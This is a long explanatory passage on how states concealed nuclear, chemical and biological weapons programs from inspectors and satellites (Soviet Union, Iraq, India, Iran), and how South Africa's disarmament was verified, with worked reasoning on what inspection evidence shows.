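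Those who did know about the program had good reason to keep quiet. The KGB watched them constantly, many lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, and only a handful could travel abroad. No Soviet newspaper or member of parliament would have taken up a complaint. The state also rewarded them with good pay and access to special shops. Many objected to the work but believed they could not safely leave.

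Some information did get out. Wampler and Blanton describe a State Department document from September 1992 whose author had spent years collecting accounts from former participants. Serguei Popov, a leading weapons scientist who moved to the United States, said that intelligence officers first questioned him eight years after he arrived. Leaks may therefore have been more common than they appear, but before Pasechnik no source was senior enough to persuade Western leaders.

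The military side has kept its secrets better than Biopreparat. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that none of the officers who ran the program has discussed it publicly except to deny that it existed or that it was offensive. Outsiders learned most of what they know from people who worked for Biopreparat, and even its managers were not cleared to know about the highest-level decisions.

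## How do states deceive inspectors and satellites?

The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons secret mainly by controlling the people who knew about them. A government that expects inspectors also has to deal with the evidence in its buildings, dust and paperwork. Iraq did this at Al Atheer, where it planned to develop and make a nuclear bomb. In an unusually frank progress report from June 1991, staff described their orders to remove evidence of the real work, take documents to hiding places, alter the buildings, prepare cover stories and rehearse with mock inspections. This account of the report comes from UNSCOM, the UN commission responsible for Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999).

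### A method for each channel

Each kind of deception works against a particular channel and leaves others open.

| Channel | Deception | Example | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Disguise buildings, or work outdoors only when no satellite is passing | Syria's outer walls around the Al Kibar reactor | Photographs from inside |
| Samples | Clean, renovate or demolish the site | Iran's razing of Lavizan-Shian | Images from before and after |
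| Declarations and interviews | Invent a civilian purpose, forge papers, rehearse staff | Iraq's "animal feed" plant at Al Hakam | Suppliers' records |
| Inspections | Delay and escort inspectors, and keep them out of some areas | Israel's walled-off elevator at Dimona | Vehicles leaving while inspectors wait |
| Informants | Tell each person only part of the secret | The Soviet program's levels of clearance | A defector senior enough to know the rest |

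States that hide evidence from one detection method often create evidence for another. Demolishing a building removes dust that inspectors could sample, but the demolition is clearly visible in satellite images. Forging receipts requires signatures from people who did not previously know there was anything to hide.

### India's 1998 tests

India surprised the US government by testing nuclear weapons on May 11 and 13, 1998. American satellites had spotted preparations at the same range, Pokhran, in 1995, and Washington had pressed India not to test. The National Security Archive writes that India learned from this episode and hid its work far better the second time. The American protest may have shown Indian officials what had given them away. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* cites a newspaper report that makes this point, headlined "U.S. May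 Have Helped India Hide Its Nuclear Activity".

Spy satellites follow predictable orbits, and India had its own satellites and experts on orbits. An Indian defense scientist told Geospatial World that his colleagues knew a lot about where each satellite was and when it would pass. Analysts quoted by The Independent thought India had timed its nuclear test preparations for gaps in American coverage. India also kept activity at the test site to a minimum. According to Clark (2021), India apparently drew American attention to its missile range at Chandipur, more than a thousand miles from the test site. A ballistic missile launch would have done this, but India did not seem to want one at the same time as the nuclear tests. Surface-to-air missiles, which were also tested at Chandipur, offered another way.

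Satellites did photograph signs of the coming tests, so deception only partly explains the failure. Because earlier pictures had looked normal, none of the image analysts responsible for India were on alert when the first clear signs arrived late on a Sunday night, hours before the first explosion. "These guys don't always look at every picture that's taken," John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists said in *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998). India also had to hide its preparations only until the explosion, which is easier than hiding a factory for years.

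### Lavizan-Shian

States commonly clean sites before inspectors arrive to defeat sampling. Iraq scrubbed its main biological weapons plant, Al Hakam, and the equipment inside it before the first biological inspection in August 1991. Iran went further at Lavizan-Shian, a site in Tehran that had housed a physics research center linked to its military. Between summer 2003 and spring 2004, while the IAEA was investigating its enrichment program, Iran tore down the buildings and removed soil. It said the city had wanted the land back after a dispute with the defense ministry.

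IAEA inspectors took soil and plant samples in June 2004 and found no nuclear material. The agency cautioned that the demolition had made detection very difficult, so the result did little to clear Iran. Commercial satellite images had recorded the demolition and drawn attention to the site. The IAEA kept asking about it and eventually included it in the undeclared nuclear program it described in 2025.

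### Iraq destroys weapons in secret

In April 1991 a high-level Iraqi committee that included Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, decided to declare only some of the country's banned weapons, mostly the less modern ones. Iraq kept back two-thirds of its operational long-range missiles and denied having a biological weapons program.

In late June, after inspectors photographed trucks carrying away uranium enrichment equipment, the committee changed its plan. Iraq secretly destroyed many of the hidden weapons that summer, although the ceasefire resolution required international supervision. It did not tell UNSCOM until March 1992. Iraq later said it had kept no written or visual records because it had not expected to have to prove the destruction. A 2006 CIA review, quoted by Time, concluded that the leadership had apparently panicked when inspections proved more intrusive than expected.

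Iraq did destroy missiles, but it also used the destruction to account for things it wanted to hide. In 1992 it claimed to have destroyed 89. UNSCOM concluded three years later that it had destroyed only 83, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). Iraq seems to have claimed the other six to hide undeclared tests and its efforts to build its own missiles.

Iraq also tampered with the wreckage. In April 1992 it showed inspectors the remains of what it said were 45 chemical warheads, and they counted 43 nose cones. Iraq later admitted planting about 25 of the nose cones. Only 20 of the warheads had been chemical, and the other 25 were biological, which Iraq was not yet ready to disclose.

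Some equipment escaped destruction. In July 1991 a major in the Special Republican Guard, an elite force close to the president, received orders to hide missile production equipment at a private villa on the edge of Baghdad. It stayed there until March 1992. UNSCOM learned about it from the major and others who had taken part.

### Moving evidence ahead of inspectors

Iraq maintained for years that it had destroyed its weapons documents. In fact, the directors of weapons sites were ordered in the summer of 1991 to pack up their most important papers and give them to the security services. The orders were not in writing and the directors got no receipts, so the transfer left hardly any record.

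UNSCOM came to believe that a small committee under the president's secretary directed the concealment. It also believed that the Special Security Organization helped carry it out and tracked the inspectors. Iraq could often remove items before the inspectors arrived because it predicted when and where they would go. It put 197 pieces of glass equipment for making chemical weapons into shipping containers, which it moved repeatedly between sites in Baghdad until 1996.

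In March 1996 UNSCOM began inspecting the organizations it suspected of hiding things. Iraq refused access to several sites and held inspectors outside others for long periods. During the standoffs in June, a U-2 surveillance aircraft photographed vehicles moving at nearby security facilities. When inspectors got in, they regularly found that files were missing, rooms had been emptied and computers had been wiped.

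Inspectors still had occasional luck. In July 1998, they found a document at Iraqi air force headquarters listing the chemical weapons Iraq had used in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector and had not returned it when UNSCOM reported in January 1999, but members of the team had recorded some of the figures. According to those figures, Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it had declared, which left those bombs unaccounted for.

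### The missing growth medium

UNSCOM made its best case against Iraq's biological program with import figures for growth medium, a mixture of nutrients for growing bacteria. Hospitals use small amounts to diagnose infections, while a weapons plant needs tonnes. In late 1994 UNSCOM discovered that an Iraqi government purchasing agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes in 1988, which Iraq said was for hospitals.

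In an April 1995 report to the United Nations, UNSCOM explained why it did not believe the growth medium was for hospitals. By Iraq's own figures, all its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the shipment would have lasted nearly two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. The medium spoils quickly once opened, and hospitals normally receive it in packages of up to a kilogram, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The order also left out the kinds hospitals used most, and the kinds it included were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacteria that make botulinum toxin.

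Iraq called the order a one-time mistake. But the health ministry had continued to buy its usual small quantities, and UNSCOM had information about further large purchases in 1989 and 1990. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* puts total imports before 1991 at 42 tonnes.

Inspectors found about 22 of the 39 tonnes still in storage, leaving 17 tonnes unaccounted for. Iraq said it had sent these to regional hospitals, where rioters had destroyed them and all the paperwork after the Gulf War. The story was suspicious because none had gone to areas without riots, such as Baghdad, and Iraq had not sent replacements to the looted hospitals, although it had plenty left. Iraq supplied documents to support its account, then admitted that it had "recreated" them. UNSCOM later established that Iraq had asked health departments in 1992 to sign fake receipts.

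The likely destination was Al Hakam. Iraq described it as a plant for making animal feed from single-celled organisms and had shown inspectors a fake laboratory there. But the plans included expensive air filters, which make sense for handling dangerous microbes but not for making feed. Iraq had also lied to a supplier about where it would install a fermenter (a tank for growing microbes) that it was buying for the site.

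None of this proved that Iraq had made a weapon. UNSCOM told the Security Council only that there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the material to make weapons and had used some of it. On July 1, 1995, Iraq admitted having produced biological agents for an offensive program, though it still denied putting them into weapons.

### Hussein Kamel's defection

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's weapons programs for long periods. He left Baghdad on August 7, 1995, and received asylum in Jordan. Iraq had been threatening to end all cooperation with UNSCOM unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month. A week after he left, Iraq dropped the threat and invited UNSCOM's chairman to Baghdad.

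On August 17 Iraqi officials told the chairman that they had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. They blamed Kamel for hiding this from the rest of the government. Three days later, when the chairman complained publicly that he had received no documents, an Iraqi general suggested that he stop at Kamel's farm on the way to his plane. In a locked chicken house there, his team found boxes containing well over half a million pages, along with microfiches, computer disks and some banned missile parts.

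Most of the papers concerned nuclear work, but others showed that Iraq had also lied about its chemical weapons. It had described its work on VX, a nerve agent, as a laboratory effort that ended in 1988. UNSCOM now concluded that Iraq had made VX on an industrial scale and had continued the program until December 1990.

The collection lacked archives from the defense ministry and from the headquarters of the organization that ran the weapons programs. The manager said Special Security officers had seized the farm about ten days before the visit, and aerial images showed that someone had removed several shipping containers shortly beforehand.

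UNSCOM's chairman met Kamel only after his team had secured the documents, when he stopped in Jordan on his way back to New York. The papers therefore came to light because Iraq feared what Kamel would say, and the CIA review reaches the same judgment. Iraq had already admitted in July, more than five weeks before the defection, that it had a program, because UNSCOM had used import figures to confront it about missing growth medium. The defection then led Iraq to admit that it had weapons.

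### What defeats deception

Iraq planned carefully for inspectors but could do little about records outside its control. For years it said that it had destroyed certain missile launchers in July 1991. UNSCOM checked old aerial images and found that this had not happened, and in August 1997 Iraq changed the date to October 1991. Iraq also said it had sent ten vehicles carrying missile parts to a remote site that July, but images showed more than a hundred vehicles there, and Iraq never explained the others.

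A second safeguard is to check that records from different places agree. UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance for each type of weapon, in which everything Iraq had bought or made should equal what it had used, destroyed and still held. This worked well for imported missiles because the foreign supplier provided delivery figures and engine serial numbers. UNSCOM could match these with fragments dug up at the destruction sites, and it accounted for 817 of 819 missiles even though Iraq had destroyed 85 of them in secret.

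Iraq made its biological weapons agents domestically and gave UNSCOM almost no production records, so it could invent figures for both what it had made and what it had destroyed. UNSCOM suspected that Iraq had adjusted the production figures it declared in 1995 to account for missing growth medium.

### Is obstruction evidence of guilt?

The ceasefire resolution required Iraq to disclose its weapons programs fully, so obstructing inspectors was a violation whether or not Iraq still had weapons. But obstruction is strong evidence of hidden weapons only if an innocent government would rarely obstruct inspectors. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a government has a secret program, and that a guilty government would obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time. Obstruction raises the probability of guilt to 90 percent if an innocent government would obstruct them 10 percent of the time,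 but only to 60 percent if an innocent government would do so 60 percent of the time.

Iraq had strong reasons to obstruct inspectors even if it had no weapons to hide. UNSCOM wanted to search the offices of the services that protected Saddam Hussein, and acknowledged that some friction was understandable. The CIA review found that analysts had focused on finding weapons and neglected what a "paranoid dictatorship" would most want to protect, including its security and reputation. The review, excerpted in the National Security Archive's *A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (2012), also judged that by the end of 1995 Iraq was mostly telling the truth. Analysts had given this possibility too little thought because Iraq had deceived them so often.

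Attempts to comply could also look like concealment. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, played the Security Council an intercepted conversation as proof of Iraqi obstruction. In it, one Iraqi commander told another to remove references to nerve agents. A later Pentagon study, described in Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, concluded that Powell had misread an effort to clear away remnants of old programs.

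Obstruction is better evidence that a government is hiding something than of what it is hiding. It is more informative when the government also refuses reasonable alternatives, such as letting inspectors take samples nearby or visit with unrelated secrets covered up. Forging documents is more incriminating than refusing access, because a government with an unrelated secret could usually keep inspectors out without inventing a false history for the material in question.

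A government may also lie about a program it has already ended. LobeLog's *Declassified CIA Document says Reasons for Iraqi deception about WMDs were misread* relates the Iraqi case to Iran's efforts to erase traces of apparent past weapons work. Iran razed the Lavizan-Shian site at about the time its leaders halted their organized bomb project. The demolition was good reason to suspect that Iran had something to hide there, but it could not show whether the work had stopped or moved elsewhere.

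## Why could South Africa show it had disarmed when Iraq could not?

Iraq had deceived inspectors for so long that by 2002 few governments believed its claim to have no banned weapons left. Apart from some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, the claim was essentially true. South Africa secretly built six nuclear devices, took them apart and announced this in 1993, and within about six months inspectors had confirmed most of its account. Both governments had to prove they had no hidden weapons after destroying much of the evidence without witnesses.

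### The case against Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies gave the president and other policymakers a joint assessment, called a National Intelligence Estimate. They judged that Iraq had biological weapons, probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and interviewed former officials. It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and destroyed its hidden biological weapons at about the same time. It found no substantial chemical stockpile.

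The US presidential commission that reviewed the intelligence on Libya also investigated this failure. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission told President Bush that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons. The commission's *Case Study* of Iraq shows that those judgments depended heavily on a few pieces of evidence.

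The nuclear claim rested mainly on aluminum tubes. In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength tubes, and a seizure abroad gave them samples. CIA analysts thought Iraq would use the tubes as centrifuge rotors. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought they were for artillery rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. They were also poorly suited to centrifuges. Before the Gulf War, Iraq had built a prototype that could separate uranium four or five times as well as a machine made from these tubes. The department calculated that Iraq would need at least 10,000 machines made from the tubes to produce enough material for one bomb a year.

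The US Army's rocket specialists supported the CIA, but they did not know the dimensions of Iraq's rocket. Iraq had copied it from an Italian model, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Italian specifications, but the agency declined in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysts also took the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of the project's importance, although an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a tube made to looser tolerances. The Survey Group later found that Iraqi engineers, under pressure from a demanding boss, had tightened the tube specifications in the hope of making the rockets more accurate.

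The Department of Energy rejected the CIA's view of the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, based on other evidence that the commission considered very thin. A department analyst later admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say Iraq was not rebuilding the program. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the overall conclusion.

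The Department of Energy based its case partly on a report that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium concentrate. The State Department's bureau doubted the supporting documents as soon as it received them in October 2002, but the CIA did not examine them properly for months. In January 2003 President Bush told Congress that, according to the British government, Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. When the IAEA received the documents, it immediately recognized them as forgeries. They had false signatures and wrong official titles, and one mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", a date that fell on a Friday.

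### Curveball

The biological claim depended on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who said that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile units to avoid inspectors. A foreign intelligence service questioned him and would not let the Americans question him themselves. The Pentagon's human intelligence service circulated almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001. It did not try to check his reliability because it considered that the analysts' job.

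There were warnings that Curveball was unreliable. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile units used, but analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily as a deception. In the autumn of 2002, a representative of the foreign service told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator. That December, one of the division's officers argued that nobody should rely on him. An analyst replied that his reports were detailed and that other information supported them. The officer pointed out that this information showed only that Curveball had been to a certain place, not that he knew of any weapons work there.

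The analyst prevailed. In February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council about the mobile laboratories. He had not heard about these doubts. The division chief says he warned the CIA's deputy director before the speech, but the deputy director does not remember this.

Three other informants had seemed to confirm the story, with one report each. Intelligence officers had already judged one of them a fabricator, but nobody had withdrawn his report, and another later took back his account. After the invasion, troops found two trailers with parts that Curveball said were like those he had described. The Survey Group concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports as fabrications in May 2004. The British, by contrast, had been able to question the Soviet defector Vladimir Pasechnik themselves.

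### What inspectors found before the war

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 after four years away. Kelley (2023) writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that Iraq now cooperated extensively, hoping to delay an invasion. The IAEA agreed with the Department of Energy that the tubes were probably for rockets. In March 2003 its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no sign of a revived nuclear program. Kelley believes the agency had thoroughly documented that there was none. He was an inspector in Iraq and is partly judging his own work, but the Survey Group reached the same conclusion.

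A separate UN team under Hans Blix, the former head of the IAEA, searched for biological and chemical weapons. It found no stockpiles, but it could not account for everything Iraq had made, because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons in 1991 without keeping records. Blix asked for several more months of inspections.

### Why the analysts were wrong

The commission thought it was reasonable in 2002 to suspect that Iraq was hiding weapons, but a mistake to let that suspicion grow until analysts required proof that Iraq had none. The size of Iraq's nuclear program had surprised them in 1991, and they did not want to underestimate the country again. When evidence contradicted their view, they often attributed it to Iraqi deception. In a memorandum on the mobile laboratories, the CIA argued that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden". In twelve years, the agencies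 produced no study of whether Saddam Hussein had destroyed his weapons.

It would have been very hard to discover that Saddam Hussein had disarmed. Perhaps six or seven senior officials knew of his decision. According to the Survey Group, he wanted the UN to lift its sanctions but also wanted Iran to think that he might still be armed. In December 2002 he surprised his own generals by telling them that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and many senior commanders still believed that it had some chemical weapons. The commission therefore blamed the intelligence agencies for not telling policymakers how little they knew, rather than for failing to learn the truth. After 1998 the CIA had no dedicated sources of its own in Iraq reporting on these weapons.

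A British inquiry led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reached similar conclusions in 2004. It found that the government's public dossier on Iraq had relied on the intelligence more heavily than its quality justified, and it doubted several of the human sources. But it considered Britain's claim that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa well founded, because the claim rested on intelligence other than the forged documents. The Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. It found a May 2001 letter in which an Iraqi embassy reported turning down an offer of uranium because of the sanctions.

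The inquiries did not settle how far politics affected the analysts. The American commission found no evidence of pressure, and the analysts it interviewed denied any. But SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States* quotes the commission's admission that it was "not authorized" to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that this left open whether the White House had pushed the agencies too hard. The Department of Energy analyst's remark suggests that the approaching war influenced at least one agency, even if nobody gave it an order.

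### How much should clean inspections lower suspicion?

Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that a country has hidden weapons, which means odds of 9 to 1. Inspectors then carry out four independent rounds of inspection. Each round has a 50 percent chance of finding the weapons if they exist. A round is certain to be clean if there are no weapons, but has only a 50 percent chance of being clean if there are some, so each clean round should halve the odds. After *n* clean rounds:

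odds = 9 × (1/2)^*n*

After four rounds, the odds that the country has weapons are 9 to 16, a probability of 9/25, or 36 percent. The analyst should now think that it probably has none.

An analyst who attributes every clean result to good hiding in effect assumes that inspectors could never have found weapons. A clean result is then equally likely whether or not weapons exist, so the analyst's belief that they exist stays at 90 percent after any number of clean inspections.

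Inspectors can rarely make their rounds fully independent. If they search the same kinds of places each time, weapons that escape the first round will probably escape the others too. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that any weapons are somewhere the inspectors will never look, and that the first round finds them if they are anywhere else. The first clean round then lowers the analyst's belief that the weapons exist to 82 percent, and further clean rounds don't change it.

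| Clean rounds | Independent rounds | Same blind spot every time | Clean results read as good hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 90% |
| 2 | 69% | 82% | 90% |
| 3 | 53% | 82% | 90% |
| 4 | 36% | 82% | 90% |

Inspectors can reduce this problem by using several methods, such as sampling, interviews and checks of purchase records, because one method may detect what another misses.

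In Iraq, the chance of detection also depended on the weapon. A revived enrichment program would have needed buildings, machinery and many specialists, so inspections that found nothing were strong evidence against it. They were much weaker evidence against a few containers of anthrax, which could have been hidden in any cellar. The CIA and the Army's rocket specialists still maintained that the tubes were for centrifuges after inspectors had returned and the IAEA had disagreed.

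### South Africa's bombs

South Africa mined large amounts of uranium and began developing its own enrichment method in the 1960s. It had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors visited only a few of its facilities. In 1971 a government minister approved secret research on nuclear explosives for use in mining. Three years later the prime minister redirected the work towards a small nuclear deterrent.

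By 1977 South Africa had dug two shafts for underground tests at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert. Soviet and American satellites photographed the site. The Nuclear Museum quotes a US official as "99 percent certain" that South Africa was preparing an atomic test. South Africa abandoned the site under international pressure. But according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the device South Africa had built by then had no uranium core, and the country's enrichment plant produced no highly enriched uranium until 1978. Historians therefore believe the 1977 test would have been a rehearsal.

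The discovery embarrassed the government but did not end the program. South Africa completed its first working device in November 1979 and made a state arms company, Armscor, responsible for building the rest. Armscor's new factory was better hidden, inside a vehicle testing center (Kelley, 2020, *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*). By the end of 1989, South Africa had six devices and parts for a seventh.

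The South African government decided in November 1989 to end its nuclear weapons program, and in February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the devices destroyed. Technicians melted down the uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 10, 1991. The corporation received the last of the weapon uranium on September 6, ten days before the country's safeguards agreement took effect.

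South Africa's first declaration to the IAEA listed hundreds of kilograms of weapon-grade uranium but did not mention the weapons. The agreement required South Africa to declare the nuclear material it had, not how it had used that material before. Many outsiders correctly guessed that it had built weapons. Waldo Stumpf, the head of the Atomic Energy Corporation, later said the government had feared that an earlier admission would lead to confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

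The IAEA sent a team of senior staff to check whether the declaration was complete. Its report, *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), describes a visit to Vastrap, which the team had asked to see after receiving information about it. The inspectors saw a metal building with a concrete floor, which their hosts said the air force used as a store and workshop. They took samples and found no evidence of nuclear testing. South Africa had indeed never carried out a test there, but the report does not mention the shafts. The inspectors also visited a building at Pelindaba, the main nuclear research center, that had been part of the weapons program, but their hosts described it only as an abandoned facility for reactor research.

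The inspectors had therefore visited two former weapons sites without identifying them as such. De Klerk disclosed the program on March 24, 1993, and invited the IAEA to examine it.

### Fifteen years of enrichment

The most important question was whether South Africa had kept back some highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could measure the uranium it declared, but they also had to work out how much it had made in total.

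Enrichment does not create or destroy uranium-235, so what goes into a plant must equal what comes out or stays behind:

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in waste + uranium-235 lost or left in the equipment

Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If the waste contains 399 kilograms and nothing is lost, the product must contain 312 kilograms. But a 5 percent error in measuring the uranium-235 in the waste would change the product figure by 20 kilograms, close to the 25 kilograms that the IAEA counts as enough for a first bomb.

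South Africa had measured its waste poorly. The pilot plant that made the weapon uranium kept good accounts of its product but had no formal system for checking waste measurements, because its managers thought the waste had little value. In 1992 the IAEA found apparent discrepancies in the uranium-235 balances of this plant and a larger one that made reactor fuel. One outside calculation after the disclosure put the uncertainty in the pilot plant's output at 256 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's standard.

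The inspectors needed another way to check the output, so they estimated how much the plant could have produced, given how it had run. Safeguards rules required South Africa to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s and "fortunately, had not been destroyed", as the IAEA noted in 1992. The records covered electricity use since 1980, equipment breakdowns, and the uranium that entered and left the plant. They showed, for instance, that technical problems had stopped production from August 1979 to July 1981. The team examined thousands of these records, checking some at random and studying in detail the periods when output had changed.

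The plant's history of breakdowns mattered because the plant had never performed as planned. Albright (2015) writes in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* that it made less weapon-grade uranium than expected and a considerable amount at lower enrichment. Anyone who estimated its output from the design alone might have concluded that South Africa was hiding material. Technical reports from the plant also explained how chemical reactions between the process gas and the equipment had caused losses.

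In September 1993 the IAEA announced that it had greatly reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant. The agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that the plant could not have made significantly more highly enriched uranium than South Africa had declared. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* partly credits the disclosure, which allowed inspectors to add up the uranium that had gone into the weapons.

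This judgment that the records were consistent did not prove that nothing was missing, and the IAEA was still investigating the discrepancy at the larger plant. Kelley reports that the agency finished checking South Africa's initial declaration by 1995 but took until 2012 to measure some of the enriched uranium in the waste. In 2010, after South Africa had accepted the Additional Protocol, the agency first included the country among the states where it believed all nuclear material was in peaceful use.

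### The missing weapons records

Inspectors had less evidence about the weapons themselves. On a presidential order, South Africa finished destroying most of its weapons documents on March 23, 1993, the day before de Klerk's speech. It had kept no records of how it dismantled the first device or the experimental models, or of how much natural and depleted uranium it had used in experiments.

Enough evidence had survived for the inspectors to test the main claims. Transfer records showed that all the highly enriched uranium sent to Armscor had come back. Logbooks described how technicians had assembled each finished weapon, and the inspectors matched the numbers on the remaining parts to these logbooks and to handwritten lists from the dismantling. When they unexpectedly found traces of highly enriched uranium at a firing site, they traced the contamination to a workshop that had handled both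 enriched and natural uranium. In July 1993 they watched crews fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

South Africa had a legitimate reason to destroy its design documents, because they could have helped someone else build a bomb. The IAEA team recommended destroying any remaining parts and drawings that would reveal important dimensions. The team asked South Africa to keep the other records for three more months in case questions came up, and then destroy those too.

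### Why South Africa was easier to believe

One important difference was that South Africa had kept its production records, so inspectors could estimate the maximum number of bombs it could have made. Iraq's biggest unresolved questions in 2003 concerned biological and chemical weapons, for which its records were much worse. The IAEA had made far more progress on Iraq's nuclear program, where it had material to measure and many captured documents. The inspectors' skill does not explain the different results, because the IAEA sent many of the same people to both countries.

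Access was also much easier in South Africa. The government let inspectors visit any site connected with the former program and agreed to every other visit they requested. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who took part in the work, stress how much they relied on this cooperation to enter closed plants and use the operating archives. The government set two limits in advance. It would not discuss the military systems for delivering the weapons, and it would not reveal its foreign sources of supply, because doing so could have led to the prosecution of people and companies still in South Africa. Kelley considers these limits reasonable and writes that they did not prevent the inspectors from reaching a conclusion. Iraq, by contrast, accepted inspections only under compulsion, spent years moving evidence to keep it from inspectors, and did not cooperate until months before the war.

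The two governments also wanted different things. South Africa's leaders, who expected elections and the end of apartheid, wanted outside confirmation that the weapons were gone and had no interest in leaving anyone in doubt. Saddam Hussein was trying to convince the UN that he had disarmed while keeping Iran unsure.

De Klerk's party had built South Africa's bombs, and it told the truth about them while still in power. Its leaders could expect their successors to take over the archives and question the staff, which made lying riskier. Saddam Hussein, by contrast, was not planning to hand over power. In Iraq, as in Syria, investigators learned much of the truth only after the government fell.

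Foreign governments also judged the two countries by different standards. They let South Africa keep hundreds of kilograms of weapon-usable uranium under safeguards, whereas the United States removed even a cylinder of uranium gas from Libya. Inspectors could attribute gaps in South Africa's accounts to careless bookkeeping, while similar gaps in Iraq's looked like evidence of hidden weapons. Iraq's past lies justified some of this suspicion, but South Africa might not have passed inspection so easily if another country had been preparing to invade it.

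The IAEA's inspections established that South Africa had given up its bombs, but they did not stop people from using the skills and equipment left over from the program. Kelley writes that in 1993 the former weapons factory was making magnets of a size and strength suitable for centrifuges, which may have helped the Khan network.

### What a state should keep

A government that may one day have to prove it has disarmed should keep its production records for as long as anyone might question its account. These should include routine papers such as electricity bills and maintenance logs, which staff produce for other purposes and which are hard to forge consistently over many years. Originals are best, and South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation gave the IAEA sample originals as well as thousands of copies.

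It should also keep its enrichment waste, although this is bulky and has little commercial value. Sharp, a US State Department official, describes how inspectors can use the waste to check a plant's history. Natural uranium contains a small amount of a third isotope, uranium-234, and enrichment removes some of it along with the uranium-235. By measuring how much uranium-234 is left in the waste, inspectors can test whether the plant produced what its owner says it did.

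Kelley's first lesson from his inspections is that nobody should destroy evidence before a thorough analysis. If possible, a state should invite inspectors before it dismantles anything. If it has to act sooner, it can film the work, record serial numbers and save damaged parts that no longer reveal the design. It should also let the people who did the work speak to inspectors, as South Africa did.

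Inspectors need to preserve their own records too. The IAEA kept the detailed files from its 1993 visits locked up in Vienna and did not share copies with member governments. By 2004 it could find almost none of them. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. Kelley had to reconstruct much of the technical history from his own knowledge of the visits.

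## How good is the overall record of detection?

South Africa revealed its bombs itself, after taking them apart. Foreigners discovered most of the other programs, and intelligence agencies usually found them before inspectors did. Detection often took years, and nobody knows how many programs were never found.

### Who starts the investigations

In 2023 Baker counted four states in which the IAEA had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. The agency's routine safeguards work did not provide the main lead in any of them. The IAEA began investigating in North Korea, Iran and Syria mainly or entirely because intelligence agencies had told it about the sites. In Iraq, it was using the special powers that the Security Council gave it after the Gulf War.

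Four cases are too few for a reliable percentage, and nearly all involve states that did not have the Additional Protocol in force. Counting facilities also understates what inspectors achieved in North Korea, where they used their own samples to show that the country's account of its plutonium was false. Still, Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at MIT, says in MIT News' *Explained* that the most powerful insights into Iran's program also came from traditional intelligence, not from inspections.

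Roberts writes in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows* that, in the four most prominent recent cases of illegal nuclear work, the IAEA apparently met its formal deadlines for detecting diversion while the work went on.

Its record at declared sites is much better. Baker found no sign that any state had tried in about fifty years to divert a bomb's worth of material from a site under comprehensive safeguards. Iraq and Yugoslavia planned to do so but never went ahead. Safeguards may have deterred them and others, or governments that wanted to cheat may have found it easier to build a secret plant. Nobody can now extend this finding to Iran with confidence, because inspectors have lost track of its enriched uranium.

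The Additional Protocol has hardly been tested. Baker knew of no state that had tried to build or run a secret plant for making nuclear material while under the Protocol. But a government planning such a plant would have good reason to refuse the Protocol.

Iran is a partial exception. According to Kemp, inspectors had used the Protocol to make at least 60 visits to places outside Iran's declared program by 2018. The Protocol later helped them find traces of work that had ended in the early 2000s, but it is still unclear how well it would help them find a plant under construction.

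### How accurate intelligence has been

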